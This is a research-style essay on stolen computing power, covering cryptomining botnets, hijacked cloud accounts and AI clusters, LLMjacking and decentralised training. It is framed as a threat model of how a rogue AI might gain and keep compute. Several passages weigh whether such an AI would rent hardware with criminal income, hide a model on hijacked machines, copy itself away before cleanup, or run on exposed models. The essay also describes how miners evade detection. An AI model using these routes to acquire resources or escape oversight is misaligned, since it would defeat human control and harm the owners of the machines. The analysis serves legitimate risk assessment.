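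Bitcoin miners soon moved from ordinary processors to graphics cards, and then to chips built only to compute Bitcoin's hash function. Monero, launched in 2014, used a hash function that needs a lot of memory, which reduced the advantage of such chips. Its developers also changed the function periodically, so a chip built for one version would be useless for the next. Ordinary processors could therefore still mine Monero competitively.

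### Bitcoin and ZeroAccess

Botnets began mining Bitcoin in 2011. For *Botcoin* (2014), Huang, Dharmdasani and colleagues collected more than 2,000 malware programs that mined it and identified ten operations behind them. Where they could, they found the addresses that received each botnet's earnings, then looked up payments from mining pools in Bitcoin's public records. The ten operations had mined at least 4,500 bitcoins in about two years, worth roughly $118,000 at the exchange rates of the time. The price of a bitcoin rose from about $10 to about $1,000 over the same period, but most operators moved their coins to an exchange within days and probably missed much of the increase.

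At the height of the Bitcoin rush, a botnet of 10,000 computers could make about $100 a day, or one cent per machine. By February 2014 it would have made less than $10 a day, because other miners had added so much hardware that was faster. Huang and colleagues also showed that a single processor's earnings fell from 20 cents a day to 0.2 cents. They concluded that mining alone was unlikely to cover the cost of building a botnet, though it was easy extra money for somebody who already had one. Botnet operators often mined openly in public pools. The people running the pools could see them but rarely acted, for fear that the botnet would flood their servers with traffic.

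ZeroAccess, a peer-to-peer botnet of Windows computers, mined Bitcoin and committed click fraud, in which infected machines click on adverts to collect fees from advertisers. Symantec (2013) infected some old office computers with it and measured their power use. A computer used 136 watts while mining and 60 when idle, and a year of mining would have earned 41 cents. If 1.9 million such computers had mined around the clock, they would have produced $2,165 worth of bitcoins a day and added about $561,000 a day, roughly 259 times as much, to their owners' electricity bills. Newer computers would have narrowed that gap, but not come close to closing it.

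The operators dropped mining in 2013. Vikram Thakur, a Symantec researcher, told CoinDesk (2013) that they did so in April, while Wyke (2013) puts it before that year's boom in the Bitcoin price. Some machines still seem to have been mining in June. The operators never explained the decision, but click fraud paid much better. Symantec's test machines each made about 1,000 false clicks a day. At that rate, the whole botnet could have earned tens of millions of dollars a year, at least a dozen times as much as mining. F-Secure says botnet operators preferred click fraud because it had been a proven source of income since 2006.

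### Coinhive

A website can also make its visitors' computers mine without infecting them. Coinhive, which appeared in September 2017, supplied a Monero miner that website owners could add to their pages. When somebody opened the page, the browser downloaded the miner, connected to Coinhive's pool and mined until the visitor left. Coinhive kept 30 per cent of the coins and paid the rest to the website owner. *A first look at browser-based Cryptojacking* (Eskandari, Leoutsarakos and colleagues, 2018) reports that several imitators appeared within weeks. One version asked visitors for permission, but far more sites used the version that didn't. Criminals also added the miner to websites they had hacked.

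Monero hides who receives its payments, so Rüth and colleagues needed an indirect way to measure Coinhive's share of Monero mining. For four weeks they asked Coinhive's servers for a new puzzle every half second. Each puzzle contained a fingerprint of the payments in the proposed block. Whenever a new block appeared, they checked whether its payments matched any fingerprint they had collected. They found that Coinhive mined about 8.5 of Monero's 720 blocks a day, or 1.18 per cent. This is a lower bound, because their equipment was sometimes out of service.

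At $120 per coin, those blocks were worth about $150,000 a month. Coinhive's total mining speed matched that of 58,000 to 292,000 browsers mining constantly, depending on how fast each one was, so a browser that mined all day earned between 2 and 9 cents. But few people leave a page open all day. After Coinhive's cut, a thousand five-minute visits would have earned the website owner between 4 and 21 cents. Rüth and colleagues doubted that mining could replace advertising.

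Coinhive closed in March 2019, just before Monero changed its hash function again. The company said that an earlier change had cut its mining speed by more than half and that Monero had lost over 85 per cent of its value in a year. The business was unprofitable even though website visitors supplied the processors and electricity for free.

### Installed miners

A miner installed as malware keeps working after the browser closes. Criminals tried to install more of these miners even as mining Bitcoin on ordinary computers stopped being profitable. Kaspersky (2017) reports that its products protected about 205,000 users from miners in 2013 and 701,000 in 2014. These figures count users for whom the attempt failed, so they don't show how many computers were mining.

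Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil measured the income directly in *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem* (2019). They began with 4.5 million malware samples from 2007 to 2019 and found about a million that mined. A miner has to send its pool a payment address, so they extracted the addresses from the code or ran the malware and watched it connect. Many pools publish the total they have paid to each address. The researchers added up these payments and grouped samples that shared an address, a server or other infrastructure into campaigns.

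They found 2,235 Monero campaigns, which had mined about 741,000 coins, or 4.37 per cent of the Monero in circulation. The coins were worth about $58 million if the operators sold them when they received them. The true total was higher, because one pool popular with criminals didn't publish its payments.

Ten of the 2,235 campaigns earned 60 per cent of the coins, while 2,013 earned fewer than 100 coins each. The largest campaign, which the researchers named Freebuf, mined more than 163,000 coins in three years, worth about $20 million. In September 2018 the researchers reported its wallet addresses to the biggest mining pools, and the next month pools closed the accounts of two of them. More than 5,000 internet addresses had been mining for one of these wallets and more than 8,000 for the other. The operator moved to another pool, but the campaign's income fell considerably.

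Changes to Monero's hash function disrupted mining malware more widely than bans did. After each change, an operator had to install new mining software on every infected machine. Only 28 per cent of the campaigns were active after the change of April 2018, 11 per cent after the one that October, and 3.5 per cent after the one in March 2019. Some campaigns would have ended anyway, and the data stop only weeks after the last change, when some operators may still have been updating. But many operators evidently could not or did not update their infected machines. Those who had paid another criminal to install their miner through a botnet would have had to pay again.

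Smominru's operators kept much closer control of their machines. *Smominru Monero mining botnet making millions for operators* reports that the security company Proofpoint and its partners used a sinkhole to count more than 526,000 infected Windows computers in early 2018. Proofpoint believed that most were servers rather than home computers. Since May 2017 the botnet had mined about 8,900 Monero coins, worth $2.8 million to $3.6 million at that week's prices, or $5 to $7 per machine over about eight months.

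Proofpoint asked the mining pool that Smominru used to ban the botnet's payment address, and the pool did so after several days. The operators registered new domain names and began mining to a new address at the same pool. They got back to two-thirds of their earlier mining speed but may have lost control of a third of the botnet.

### The price of a machine

At the time of the count, Smominru was mining about 24 coins a day, worth $8,500, or 1.6 cents per infected machine. If only 27 per cent of the machines were online at once, as in the Torpig botnet, each online machine earned about 6 cents a day. The lower figure is probably closer to the truth, because servers usually stay on all day.

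| Operation | Income per machine per day |
|---|---|
| Storm's pharmacy spam, 2008 | Up to 10 cents per sending machine |
| Bitcoin botnet of 10,000 computers, at its best | 1 cent |
| The same botnet in February 2014 | Less than 0.1 cents |
| Smominru, early 2018 | 1.6 cents |
| Coinhive, mid-2018 | 2 to 9 cents per browser mining all day |

The amounts are small because anyone can mine. When mining pays well, people with cheap electricity and efficient hardware do more of it, and the difficulty rises until they earn little more than their costs. A hijacked office computer competes with them and earns only what it would cost them to make the same number of guesses. Proofpoint thought desktop computers could no longer mine Monero effectively, although a large botnet could still make its operators a good deal of money. Thieves can get much faster machines by hijacking cloud accounts, but they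 still compete with every other miner.

As with Storm, an AI that could rent hardware would probably do better to spend the botnet's income on renting than to run on the hijacked machines. Smominru's $8,500 a day would have rented about 177 data-centre AI chips around the clock, at the same assumed price of $2 an hour. An AI that could not rent, because no company would accept it as a customer or because it had to stay hidden, might value the hijacked machines far more highly. Their value to it would depend on how few alternatives it had, which mining income doesn't measure.

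Mining income also does not reflect some of the differences between computers that matter most to an AI. A computer with 32 gigabytes of memory earns about as much from mining as one with 8 gigabytes and the same processor, but only the first can hold the 15-gigabyte compressed model described earlier. An operator who ranked machines by mining income could easily overlook the ones best suited to running a model.

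### Load, heat and noise

Mining keeps a processor busy for hours at a time, which slows down other programs, heats the computer and makes its fans louder. The extra 76 watts in Symantec's test would have added about $9 a month to an owner's electricity bill. An owner may see the miner at the top of Windows' Task Manager, which lists running programs and how much of the processor each one uses.

Malware authors have responded by making their miners harder to notice. Some mine only when nobody is using the computer, and some slow down or stop when Task Manager opens. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil found an online service that built customised miners with such features for $13. These precautions reduce the operator's income. If a computer is idle for 16 hours a day, a miner that runs at half speed during those hours does a third of the work it could do at full speed around the clock.

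Network traffic can also reveal a miner, because it has to communicate with its pool. A company can block the addresses of known pools, but some operators get around this by registering their own domain name that points to the pool. Others send all their machines' work through a proxy, which also hides the botnet from the pool by making it look like one powerful computer. Users on underground forums advised anyone with more than about 2,000 bots to use a proxy.

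Of the 15 hidden mining campaigns that earned more than 10,000 coins, eight had run for about four years. Individual machines may have been infected for much less time, since the operators could replace those they lost.

An AI model running on a hijacked computer would produce similar heat and noise, and it would be harder to hide from the owner. A miner uses little memory and can stop as soon as somebody touches the mouse. A 15-gigabyte model would fill nearly all the memory of a 16-gigabyte computer, so the owner's programs would run very slowly unless the model was removed from memory. Loading it again so that it could resume work would take 30 seconds from a disk that reads 500 megabytes per second. On a computer that somebody used every few minutes, the model would spend much of its time loading.

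## Mining and model theft on hijacked cloud servers

Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft rent out computers by the hour or second, including machines with AI chips that very few households own. Criminals have stolen this computing power for years, mostly to mine cryptocurrency and more recently to use AI models at someone else's expense. They usually get far fewer machines than the operator of a home botnet, but the machines are much better suited to running a large model.

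### How thieves get in

Some thieves log in with a customer's password or access key and rent new machines, and the provider bills the customer. Programmers sometimes accidentally publish their keys with their code. SecurityWeek's *Hacker Behind $2 Million Cryptocurrency Mining Scheme Arrested in Ukraine* mentions an attacker who for two years collected such keys from the code-sharing site GitHub within minutes of their appearing and used them to rent mining machines from Amazon.

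Other thieves take over machines that the customer is already running. They look for software that the customer has connected to the internet without a password or failed to update. Often this software manages containers, which are packages that include a program and everything it needs to run. Whoever controls this software can start programs on every machine it manages.

Tesla lost computing power to intruders after leaving a console for Kubernetes, a widely used container manager, open to the internet without a password. Hackett (2018) reports in *Tesla Hackers Hijacked Amazon Cloud Account to Mine Cryptocurrency* that the console held credentials for Tesla's Amazon account. When the security company RedLock found the console in January 2018, somebody was already mining cryptocurrency in the account. The intruders appeared to have kept their processor use low on purpose, and RedLock could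 not tell how much they had mined.

### What one account can do

Someone who hijacks a cloud account can rent more machines within minutes, while a hijacked home computer contributes only its own hardware. The rented machines can also be far more powerful than a home computer. An AI chip with 80 gigabytes of memory can hold the uncompressed 60-gigabyte model described earlier. It reads its memory at about 2,000 gigabytes per second, so one pass through the weights takes 0.03 seconds. If the chip processes 30 texts at once, adding one token to each per pass, it produces about 1,000 tokens per second. A rented machine with eight such chips produces about 8,000.

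The chain of twenty home computers described earlier takes a second to produce each token of a text, so even working on 20 texts at once, it would produce only about 20 tokens per second. On these assumptions, one rented machine produces as many tokens per second as 400 such chains, or 8,000 home computers.

Providers limit what an account can rent, and a new customer's quota for machines with AI chips is often zero until the provider approves a request for more. Customers can set billing alerts that warn them when spending passes a chosen amount, and providers' abuse teams look for signs of mining, such as connections to known pools. An established company's account is a better target than a new one because it already has high quotas and a large bill in which extra spending may go unnoticed. Billing alerts do little against a thief who uses machines the customer was already paying for.

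Charles Parks, a Nebraska cryptocurrency influencer, got past these limits by lying. From January to August 2021, he opened many accounts with two cloud providers under various names. He told one provider that he was building a training company that would serve 10,000 students at once, according to *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York. The same office's *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (2024) adds that the providers raised his service levels and let him defer payment. He deflected their questions about his data usage and unpaid bills.

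Parks used more than $3.5 million worth of computing to mine nearly $1 million in cryptocurrency. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud, and in August 2025 a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison. Over eight months, $3.5 million comes to about $14,400 a day, enough to run 300 AI chips around the clock at the price of $2 per chip per hour assumed earlier. Parks needed only plausible messages, which a language model can write. He didn't need a stolen password or a software flaw.

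### What the mining cost

TeamTNT, a hacking group that may consist of one person, has attacked cloud servers since 2019. *The Real Cost of Cryptomining* (Lang, 2022) describes how the security company Sysdig estimated the damage. Sysdig traced about 40 Monero coins, worth $8,100, to the group's known payment addresses. It then mined Monero on various types of rented Amazon machine and found that one coin typically cost about $11,000 to produce. Forty coins at that price would cost $440,000, close to Sysdig's published estimate of $430,000. Victims therefore paid about $53 for every dollar TeamTNT made.

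The $430,000 is an estimate of what the mining would have cost at Amazon's prices, although Sysdig (2022) presented it as cloud bills. TeamTNT often took over servers that were already running, so some owners may have paid nothing extra. The ratio also depends on the price of Monero, which was then about $200. At $400, the ratio would have been about 27 to 1.

Parks's ratio was only about 3.5 to 1. Cryptocurrency prices were high in 2021, and he also mined Ether, which suited graphics processors. Most cloud servers don't have graphics processors, so thieves who take whatever servers they can find usually mine Monero.

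Thieves who use stolen computing power to mine coins recover only a small part of its value. A stolen cloud account that can rent AI chips, unlike a botnet of home computers, would therefore be worth more to a rogue AI for running models than for mining. At $2 per chip-hour, $430,000 of computing is 215,000 chip-hours, while the $8,100 earned by mining with it would buy about 4,000.

The case with the most machines comes from Ukraine, where police arrested a 29-year-old man on 9 January 2024, according to a Europol statement that IEU Monitoring (2024) reprinted. The Ukrainian authorities said he had broken into more than 1,500 accounts by guessing passwords and had created over a million virtual computers to mine cryptocurrency. A virtual computer is a software imitation of a machine, and one physical server can run many.

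The operator of the Ukrainian scheme is believed to have mined about $2 million, or $2 for each of its million virtual computers. A machine in the Smominru botnet, which earned 1.6 cents a day, would have made that in about four months, and the Ukrainian scheme ran for much longer. The million is therefore probably the total number of virtual computers used over the whole period, just as a botnet's footprint is the total number of machines it has infected.

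### Clusters built for AI

In March 2024, the security company Oligo reported that intruders had taken over hundreds of clusters of linked computers running Ray, an open-source program that spreads AI work across many machines. Oligo called the attacks ShadowRay. Ray accepts work from anyone who can connect to it, because its developer, Anyscale, expects customers to keep it on a closed network. Anyscale considered the open access a design choice and did not issue a fix, so many security scanners ignored the problem.

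Most of the machines had graphics processors, which the intruders used for mining. Oligo estimated that the machines the intruders might have taken were worth almost $1 billion. This estimate is loose because it includes machines they might have reached as well as those Oligo saw them using. The most expensive type cost $858,480 a year to rent, so $1 billion would have rented fewer than 1,200 of them for a year.

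*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second campaign by different attackers. It spread like a worm, using hijacked clusters to search for others. By then, more than 200,000 Ray servers were reachable from the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first report. Some were researchers' decoys, and Lumelsky and Elbaz confirmed only a portion as vulnerable or compromised. As with Mirai, several groups competed for the same machines and shut down one another's programs.

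One hijacked cluster had more than 1,000 machines and would have cost $3 million to $4 million a year to rent, or only 34 to 46 cents per machine per hour. Lumelsky and Elbaz put the price of an A100, the AI chip the attackers particularly wanted, at $3 to $4 an hour, so most of the machines can't have contained one. The same money would have rented about 100 A100s, which would run a large model much better than 1,000 ordinary servers.

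The attackers' software measured each cluster's hardware and then requested 60 per cent of it to avoid attention, though the processors on some clusters were almost fully loaded. On a cluster with A100 chips, 23.9 gigabytes of chip memory were in use while Ray's control panel showed the chips as idle. Lumelsky and Elbaz took this as a sign of a hidden miner. The compressed 15-gigabyte model would need less memory, so it might also have escaped notice, at least until the owner needed the chips.

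The intruders could also reach valuable AI models. One server gave access to a 240-gigabyte archive of a company's source code, models and datasets. Lumelsky and Elbaz warn that attackers could have stolen models like these, but they give no evidence that anyone did.

PoeLLM, a mining botnet that appeared in April 2026, infected more than 3,400 servers, most of them in the United States and Western Europe. Help Net Security's *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* reports that most of these servers seemed to be running outdated AI services such as LiteLLM, which passes requests to different models, and Ollama, which runs open-weight models on the owner's hardware. Hundreds of others ran a PDF converter or a tool for storing code. The infected servers mined cryptocurrency and searched for other servers to infect.

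Servers infected with PoeLLM found the address of their command server in a poem on GitHub. Four words in the poem stood for the four numbers in the address, and the operator changed them 11 times. Unlike the blockchain record that Kimwolf used, the poem could be deleted, so the trick mainly helped to hide the address. When Lumen published its findings, three of the 12 command servers were still active and the botnet was still infecting new machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say*. The 3,400 figure counts all servers infected since April, not the number infected at any one time.

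### Running on strangers' models

A thief can get an AI model's output by sending requests to somebody else's model. Sysdig named this LLMjacking in 2024, after finding attackers who used stolen cloud credentials to reach commercial models. The victim pays the provider's fee for each token or, if they host the model themselves, the cost of running the server.

Sophos' *AI Security Report 2026* documents a criminal trade in access keys for Claude, ChatGPT and Grok. In August 2026, the SANS Internet Storm Center's *The Coding-Agent Trap* described a decoy model server that somebody had added, without asking, to a service offering "free" AI models. A programmer's AI assistant then connected to the decoy and sent it details of the files the assistant was working on.

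In January 2026, the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported finding 175,000 Ollama model servers in 130 countries that anyone could reach from the internet, according to F5's *AI capabilities are advancing faster than AI security*. Many of these probably ran small models on ordinary computers. A decoy Ollama server recorded more than 91,000 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. Enterprise Security Tech's *Attackers Are Quietly Mapping the AI Stack* describes one of the campaigns behind them as a systematic census of exposed models.

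In the summer of 2026, Symantec captured an attack agent built to run on exposed AI models. Its operators mistook one of Symantec's decoys for an unprotected AI service and sent it their full instructions. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* reports that the operators instructed the model to find targets, break into them, steal databases and passwords, and install miners. The model had about 74 tools and was to continue for up to 100,000 steps without asking a person for approval.

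The decoy didn't carry out the instructions, and Symantec gives no count of successful compromises. The decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, but most came from people looking for models, trying stolen keys or searching for exposed settings files. Symantec's evidence shows that somebody built the agent and tried to use it, but not that it worked.

The design still matters because it avoids having to move a large model around. The agent has no model of its own, and its operators send only text and tool descriptions, which are a tiny fraction of the size of a model's weights.

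An agent that runs on someone else's model depends on access that other people have left open. If each step required 500 tokens and the model produced 50 per second, 100,000 steps would take nearly 12 days, during which the owner could switch the server off or the provider could cancel the key. The agent would also be only as capable as the model it found. If a rogue AI whose goals came from its own training continued on a stranger's model, it would keep only the goals it could put into the instructions, and the other model might not follow them.

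### How long the thieves lasted

Few sources report how long a thief held a particular machine. The known times mostly describe whole operations.

| Case | Duration | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Parks, 2021 | About 8 months | The whole fraud |
| Ukraine, from 2021 | At least a year | Start of the scheme until the provider went to Europol in January 2023 |
| ShadowRay, 2023–24 | Nearly 7 months | Earliest known intrusion until Oligo's report |
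| ShadowRay 2.0, 2024–25 | Possibly 14 months | Suspected start until discovery |
| PoeLLM, 2026 | 7 or 8 weeks | First command address until researchers noticed the botnet |

Oligo wrote that the first ShadowRay intruders had held some machines for at least seven months, but the oldest intrusion it could date, on 5 September 2023, was slightly less than seven months before its report. MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay* also dates the campaign from September 2023 to March 2024. Trend Micro's *Tesla and Jenkins Servers Fall Victim to Cryptominers* confirms that nobody published how long the mining at Tesla had lasted.

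Attackers may have held individual machines for much less time than the table suggests. In the second ShadowRay campaign, the longest remote-control session that Lumelsky and Elbaz mention had been open for 22 hours, although the malware could have been there longer. The typical theft is probably also shorter than these cases, because a company that notices a miner after a day and deletes the machine has little reason to tell anyone.

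Cleanup was quick once somebody noticed. Tesla closed its console within about two business days of RedLock's report, whereas many Conficker infections lasted for years. A company can replace a hijacked virtual machine with a clean one, and it has a reason to because it pays for the machine. Noticing the theft takes longer, particularly when the thief limits the load. On a decoy model server, Akamai found a miner that used at most half of the processor and hid its traffic in a peer-to-peer network.

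Removing one customer's infection doesn't stop the attackers from continuing elsewhere. On 5 November 2025, the code-hosting site GitLab deleted the account that supplied the ShadowRay 2.0 malware, and the attackers were using GitHub five days later. When GitHub blocked them on 17 November, they opened a new account within two hours.

An AI on a hijacked cluster might likewise run unnoticed for months and then lose every machine there within a couple of days. Sending a copy elsewhere beforehand would be much easier than from a home computer. A 10-gigabit connection, common in data centres, can transfer the full 60-gigabyte model in 48 seconds if the receiving machine's connection is as fast.

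## What volunteer computing shows about scattered machines

There seems to be no documented case of a botnet running a large AI model. The nearest legal equivalent is volunteer computing, in which people donate their computers' spare time to science. It shows what scattered machines can do under good conditions, because the owners install the software themselves and nobody tries to remove it. A hijacker would probably get less work out of the same computers.

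### How BOINC copes with unreliable computers

Many volunteer projects use BOINC, software that a team at the University of California, Berkeley, began developing in 2002. The team's leader explains how it works in *BOINC* (Anderson, 2019). A project divides its calculation into jobs that each take about an hour. A volunteer's computer requests a job from the project's server, downloads the program and data, does the calculation and uploads the result. The volunteer's computer always starts the connection, as most bots do.

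Some computers return wrong answers because their hardware is faulty or their owner cheats. BOINC can send the same job to two unrelated computers and accept the result if their answers agree. If they don't, it sends the job to a third. Checking every job this way would at least halve the network's capacity, so BOINC keeps a record of each computer and rarely checks those that have been right many times in a row. A rogue AI would need similar precautions, since researchers have often joined botnets by posing as infected machines.

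Every job has a deadline, which may be weeks away. If no result has arrived by then, the server gives the job to another computer. Programs also save their progress every few minutes, so a computer can resume a job after being switched off. These methods work well when a project has a great many jobs and can finish them in any order, but they are much less useful for urgent work. Anderson notes that BOINC had no way to finish a particular job as fast as possible, and that a few slow computers could hold up a whole batch.

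### What the machines deliver

Anderson cites studies suggesting that desktop computers are available for volunteer work about 60 per cent of the time, and mobile devices about 40 per cent. The earlier example of a model split across twenty home computers used a figure of 95 per cent. At 60 per cent, and with no spares, all twenty would be available at the same time for about 20 minutes a year.

Volunteered devices also run far below the speed their hardware can reach in theory. In late 2018, about 700,000 devices were taking part in volunteer projects. Together they averaged 93 petaflops (93 × 10^15 arithmetic operations per second), or 133 billion operations per second per device. A new home computer, counting its graphics processor, could in theory do more than 3 trillion, so the average device delivered about 4 per cent of that. Some devices were older, many were switched off for part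 of the day, and few programs make full use of a graphics processor.

Even so, most of the work must have come from graphics processors. The devices' main processors averaged 16.5 billion operations per second, so all 700,000 running constantly would have supplied only about 12 of the 93 petaflops. A botnet of computers without good graphics cards would have much less computing power than expected for its size.

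Volunteer projects did far better than the thousandth that Steinhardt's engineers guessed for a large model, but the projects' computers never had to work together.

### SETI@home and Folding@home

SETI@home began in 1999 and searched recordings from radio telescopes for signals from other civilisations. *HEP@Home*, a paper about a similar system for physics, credits it with about a million computers and 60 teraflops (60 trillion operations per second), five times as much as a large supercomputer of the time. That averages 60 million operations per second per computer, when an ordinary PC could do around a billion, so many of the computers probably contributed very little.

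At first, SETI@home volunteers had to install a new version of the program whenever the scientists changed their analysis. *SETI@home* (2025) describes how the project moved to BOINC in 2005, which let it update the program without the volunteers' help. The project stopped sending out work in March 2020 without having confirmed a signal.

By then volunteer computing had been shrinking for years. Anderson reports that early press coverage attracted about a million volunteers, of whom some 200,000 remained by 2018. In November 2021, BOINC had about 136,000 active computers with a combined average of 20 petaflops. Both figures were around four-fifths below Anderson's 2018 totals, though the two counts may not have covered the same projects.

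Folding@home, which simulates how proteins move, grew enormously early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when it studied the coronavirus's proteins. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts its peak at 2.4 × 10^18 operations per second, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined. The network shrank as the emergency passed.

Both projects suited scattered computers because their work could be split into independent pieces. One computer could search a short stretch of recordings without the others' results, and Folding@home could run many separate simulations of the same protein. Each piece fitted in an ordinary computer's memory and needed little data for the amount of calculation. Volunteer projects like these have led to papers in *Nature*, *Science* and other leading journals. Anderson considers volunteer computing less suitable for work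 that needs a very large memory or a lot of communication. A large language model split between computers can need both.

### Running a split model with Petals

Petals, a system released in 2022, runs language models too large for any one participant's computer. A language model consists of a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one before. In Petals, each machine holds a few consecutive layers and passes its output to the next machine, as in the earlier chain of twenty home computers.

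*Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023) reports using Petals to run models with 70 billion and 176 billion weights. Petals was up to ten times as fast as offloading, in which a single computer keeps the weights in ordinary memory or on disk and copies them to its graphics card as needed. But offloading is slow. At two bytes per weight, the smaller model takes up 140 gigabytes, and copying that to a graphics card at 25 gigabytes per second takes 5.6 seconds per token. A tenfold improvement would still leave more than half a second per token.

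Petals can also continue when a machine disappears. The user's computer keeps a copy of the data it sends to each machine. If one disappears, Petals finds another with the same layers, and the user's computer sends it the saved copy. The replacement can then rebuild the missing data without starting the whole text again.

Such a system needs several machines for each set of layers. Suppose a model is split into twenty sets and eight home computers hold each one. If each computer is available 60 per cent of the time, at least one copy of every set will be available about 99 per cent of the time. That takes 160 computers instead of 20, though the extra ones can work on other texts while they are on. The calculation assumes that people switch their computers off independently, but most people in the same country do so at night, so an operator would want machines in several time zones.

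### Training with rare exchanges

Training is harder to spread out than running a finished model. In the usual method, many machines each hold a copy of the model and work through different examples. Before any of them can take the next step, they have to exchange and average the changes to the weights that each has computed. Epoch AI calculates that over home connections with uploads of 60 megabits per second, one exchange would take about eight days for a model with 671 billion weights, the size of DeepSeek v3. Training that model took about 235,000 steps, so the exchanges alone would take more than 5,000 years.

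In DiLoCo, a method published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps and then calculates how much its weights have changed. The sites average these changes, use the average to update the shared model, and start again from the updated version. This reduces communication between sites by a factor of 500 with only a small loss of quality.

Training becomes less efficient as sites are added, because the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. Going from one site to eight has about the same effect as dividing the computing power by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computing power as a single data centre to produce an equally good model (10,000 is roughly 8^4.4, and 1.5^4.4 is roughly 6). Nobody has tested the method with close to that many sites.

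DiLoCo also doesn't reduce the memory each site needs, because every site holds the whole model. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) identifies this as one of the main limits on open participation. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes per weight, while running the model takes two, because in training the machine also stores the proposed changes and running averages of earlier ones. Training a model with 10 billion weights therefore takes about 160 gigabytes, far more than a gaming computer's graphics card has.

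### Whose machines trained the models

Several groups have used such methods to train models over the internet. The table shows three of the largest runs for which the number and type of machines are known. The H100 and B200 are data-centre AI chips made by Nvidia.

| Run | Weights | Training text | Contributors at once | Hardware per contributor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion tokens | Up to 14 | Eight H100 chips |
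| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | Up to 20 | At least eight B200 chips |
| Pluralis-8B, 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion tokens | About 60 | A graphics card with at least 24 gigabytes of memory |

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes its training run as the largest of its kind. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and at least 70 participants did over the whole run. Their machines trained for 20 minutes at a time, then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging changes to the model, compressed to less than a 146th of their full size. The finished model scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, slightly above the 65.6 per cent of Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in data centres and released in 2023.

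Another project, Psyche, trained a 40-billion-weight model called Consilience on 1.2 trillion tokens, but admitted only approved participants. The version that Lidin and colleagues tested scored 24.2 per cent on the multiple-choice test MMLU, no better than guessing among the four answers to each question.

A server with eight B200 chips costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so the Covenant run was spread across organisations or investors rather than households. The same is true of INTELLECT-1, whose 14 sites had 112 H100s between them.

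Pluralis-8B came closest to using home machines. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues describe it in *Agora* (2026). They split the model into seven stages, so no participant's machine had to hold all of it. They admitted gaming and workstation graphics cards, plus one type of data-centre card, the L40S. Over 40 days, 330 contributed machines took part, joining 669 times and leaving 607 times in total. Each of the five middle stages usually had about 15 machines, so the work could continue when one left. Per unit of rated hardware speed, the network was 63 per cent as productive as a cluster of H100s.

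But these were not typical home computers. Half had at least 504 gigabytes of ordinary memory, whereas a gaming computer usually has 16 to 64, and 22 per cent used the L40S, a data-centre graphics card. Many were probably rented servers with consumer graphics cards. Contributors also needed at least 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory, a download speed of 200 megabits per second and an open network port, which home routers normally block.

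Pluralis, the company behind the run, also supplied 44 machines from a data centre. These machines ran the first and last stages alone and helped with the middle ones. If all 44 had the same rated speed, as the figures for the first and last stages suggest, Pluralis provided about 56 per cent of the network's computing power.

A contributed machine stayed for about three days on average, judging by the number of arrivals and the number present at once. Storm's workers, by comparison, stayed connected to the researchers' proxies for 40 minutes. After downloading the model, a new machine in the Pluralis run needed another 500 training steps, or nearly seven hours at the network's normal speed, to catch up before its work counted. A home computer on for eight hours a day would have spent most of that time catching up, and would probably have had to start again the next morning.

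*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) mentions an older project that is better evidence of what ordinary machines can do. In 22 days, volunteers with consumer hardware finished a training run that would have taken eight V100s, an earlier Nvidia data-centre chip, more than three months. Their machines therefore matched at least 33 V100s. But each machine had to hold the whole model, which kept the model small.

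Reinforcement learning resembles BOINC's independent jobs more closely. A model makes many attempts at a problem, and training then favours whatever the best attempts did. Machines can produce these attempts separately, using a version of the model that is a few steps out of date. INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 machines in this way to improve an existing model with 32 billion weights. An AI with enough hijacked machines might be able to do the same, but each machine would need 64 gigabytes of fast memory to hold a model of that size at two bytes per weight.

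### Is the gap to the frontier closing?

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest AI training runs over the internet had used about 1,000 times less computing than the largest runs in data centres. Computing for the internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest data-centre runs. If both trends continued, the gap would close in five to five and a half years.

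Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) goes further, arguing that independent contributors are closing the gap faster than either the United States or China. It describes the Pluralis run as using thousands of graphics processors entirely outside corporate data centres. That doesn't match the account by Avraham and colleagues, who had about 60 contributors at once and ran part of the model in a data centre.

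There are better reasons to take the trend seriously. Epoch AI points out that INTELLECT-1 used only two fairly simple ways of reducing communication, and that developers could combine several newer ones to train much larger models. It expects finding enough hardware to be a bigger obstacle than slow connections. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) explains that training spread across many places could be much harder for governments to regulate than training in a single large data centre, which is easy to detect.

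However, the growth seems to have slowed in 2026. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so Covenant-72B used about 4.8 × 10^23 operations. The biggest runs that Epoch AI had counted by the end of 2025 already used 6 × 10^22 to 6 × 10^23 operations. At 20-fold a year, the record should have grown more than fourfold by the middle of 2026, but in late July Fair Observer still named the 72-billion-weight model as the largest. Half a year is too short to show that the trend has ended.

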